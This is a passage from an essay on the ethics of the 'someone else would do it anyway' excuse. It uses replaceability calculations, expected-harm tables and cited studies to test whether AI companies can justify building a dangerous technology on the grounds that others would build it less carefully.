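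Glover reports an objection from the philosopher David Lyons that the answer to "What if everyone did the same?" depends on how we describe the act. If all scientists worked on chemical weapons, the result would be terrible. But if the only scientists who did so were those who would otherwise be replaced by someone equally good, the result would be much the same as if they had refused. We can avoid this problem by leaving other people's behaviour out of the description, but following the answer can then be dangerous. A state that disarmed because it would be good if every state did might be destroyed by one that hadn't.

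Other people's reasoning can still affect whether the forecast in step 1 is true. Suppose nine other chemists could do George's job, and each has an independent 50 per cent chance of refusing it. The chance that all nine refuse is about 0.2 per cent, so George is almost certainly replaceable. If each has a 95 per cent chance of refusing, the chance that all nine refuse is about 63 per cent, and George's refusal would probably leave the post empty. "Someone else will" is therefore a more reliable prediction in a profession where most people accept the excuse than in one where most reject it.

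Some evidence suggests that norms affect how people use the excuse. In *The limits to moral erosion in markets*, Bartling and Özdemir (2023) ran experiments in which people could justify a selfish choice on the ground that a competitor would otherwise make it. In their working paper, they reported that people didn't use this excuse when a social norm condemned the selfish choice. They are more cautious in the published version, concluding only that the data are consistent with a clear norm limiting the excuse's influence.

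### Counting only the difference

Even if we grant step 3, we need to know how much difference a builder makes. That depends on replaceability, the degree to which someone else would do the same thing if you did not. 80,000 Hours first used the idea to correct people's estimates of the good they do. A surgeon who performs 100 life-saving operations saves fewer than 100 lives, because another surgeon would have performed some of them. The same correction applies to harm, but as 80,000 Hours later stressed, replaceability shows only that the difference is smaller than it looks, not that it is small.

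Suppose a technology will cause 100 units of harm if you build it now. If you abstain, there is a 10 per cent chance that nobody builds it and a 90 per cent chance that someone else does so a year later. The delay gives people time to prepare, so the later version causes 95 units of harm. The expected harm if you abstain is 0.9 × 95, or 85.5 units. Building therefore adds 14.5 units of expected harm, even though someone else would very probably have built it anyway.

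The result changes a good deal with the estimates:

| Chance that someone else builds | Harm if they do | Expected harm if you abstain | Harm added by your building |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| 99% | 100 | 99 | 1 |
| 90% | 95 | 85.5 | 14.5 |
| 50% | 95 | 47.5 | 52.5 |
| 90% | 50 | 45 | 55 |
| 90% | 120 | 108 | −8 |

"It makes no difference" is true only in the first row, where the other builder is certain to appear and will do exactly as much harm as you would. The harm might fall to 50 if the delay gives someone time to develop a defence. In the last row, the other builder is so much more reckless than you that building first reduces the expected harm.

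Because your own version causes 100 units of harm, the last column also shows the percentage cut in harm you would need to break even. With the original estimates, a builder who claims to be safer must cut the harm by more than 14.5 per cent. Equivalently, a rival building at the same time would have to do about 17 per cent more harm than you.

The same correction applies to benefits. Suppose the technology also brings 60 units of benefit if you build it, and 57 if someone else does so a year later. By building it, you add 8.7 units of benefit and 14.5 of harm, so the harm is still larger than the benefit. A company can't say that the harm would have happened anyway and also take full credit for the benefits, because someone else would probably have supplied those too.

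Replaceability can make the remaining harm small enough for the builder's own rewards to outweigh it. In this example, a salary worth 10 units to the builder would not outweigh a net harm of 40, but it would outweigh the 5.8 that the builder adds. An impartial consequentialist would object that the other builder would have earned a salary too. MacAskill makes an exception for money that the builder gives away, since a typical replacement would give away very little.

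### Why builders judge this badly

The harm added by building is the difference between two large numbers, so a small error in either can change it a lot. If a builder puts the chance of a replacement at 99 per cent instead of 90 and overlooks the benefit of a year's delay, neither mistake would look unreasonable on its own, but together they would lead the builder to think that a 1 per cent reduction in harm is enough for building to add none.

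Builders have reasons to make both mistakes. They want to do the work, and many stand to make money from it. They may also need to recruit others, which Drago thinks is why Mechanize calls automation inevitable. In Danzer and Holzmann's study of consumers, the same excuse affected people's beliefs about how common selfish behaviour was and made it morally easier for them to behave selfishly. A laboratory founder may be more careful than a consumer in an experiment, but also has far more to gain. The people who go ahead also tend to be those who most underestimate the harm, a problem known as the unilateralist's curse.

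Experience does little to correct these errors, because once a company has built something, nobody can observe what would have happened if it had refused. Even 80,000 Hours, which had thought about the question for years, admitted in 2015 that it had sometimes presented replaceability too simply and had used it as a partial defence of taking harmful jobs.

Two further complications make this calculation harder for an individual employee. First, employers usually offer a job to the candidate they think will do it best. If the work is harmful, that candidate may well do more harm than the next one, which is the opposite of George's situation. Second, the person you displace takes another job. Todd (2012), in *Which ethical careers make a difference?*, calls this the iteration effect: one person's choice moves a chain of people from job to job, so comparing yourself only with your immediate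 replacement gives the wrong answer. If George took the post, his keener rival might join another weapons laboratory, in which case George would have slowed one programme but sped up another.

### "Better us than them"

The AI founders argue that careful people should build a dangerous technology before careless people do. This is a better argument than "it makes no difference", but the two are hard to combine, because a company can't easily claim both that its choices have no effect and that the world will be much safer if it takes part. If it has enough talent and money to make AI safer, it probably has enough to make AI arrive sooner.

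The argument that someone else would do it can be correct. Schindler deliberately ran his factories less efficiently than another manager would have, and the people he saved were proof that he made a difference. But AI companies that use the argument usually want to be among the leaders, so they can't reduce the harm by doing the work badly, as Schindler did, and have to show instead that they do it more safely than others would.

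A company needs evidence that it is more careful than its likely replacement if it wants to justify building something on the grounds that someone else would do it worse. Good intentions aren't enough, since several rivals can each believe they are the most careful, and at most one can be right. Better evidence would come from outsiders who can compare the companies' safety tests, security and accident records.

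The builder must also remain careful under competitive pressure. Suppose it plans to reduce the harm by 20 per cent, from 100 units to 80, but will abandon its precautions if a competitor gets too close. On the original estimates, abstaining would be better if the builder had less than a 72.5 per cent chance of keeping to its plan. MacAskill recognises a similar danger for people who take lucrative jobs to give the money away, because their values may gradually change under their colleagues' influence. He suggests that they announce their intentions publicly or bind themselves by a legal deed. A company could similarly give an outside body the power to stop a release. A promise that the company can rewrite, like Anthropic's former commitment to pause, is weaker.

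Finally, the builder must not speed up its rivals. The calculation so far assumes that its entry does not lead anyone else to add to the harm. If the builder has an 80 per cent chance of keeping to its plan, the expected harm is 84 units, only 1.5 less than if it had abstained. Suppose there is also a 5 per cent chance that its entry provokes another company into building a version that causes 40 more units of harm. That raises the expected harm by 2 units to 86, so even a careful builder would make things worse by entering. New competitors can have this effect by attracting investors, training engineers who later leave, or showing that a method works. A company has no direct way to measure how much it has sped up its rivals, though it can measure its own safety record.

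A builder that relies on "better us than them" should also be able to say in advance when the argument would stop applying. If its rivals became equally careful, or if it dropped the precautions that set it apart, it would no longer have reason to think its participation reduced the harm.
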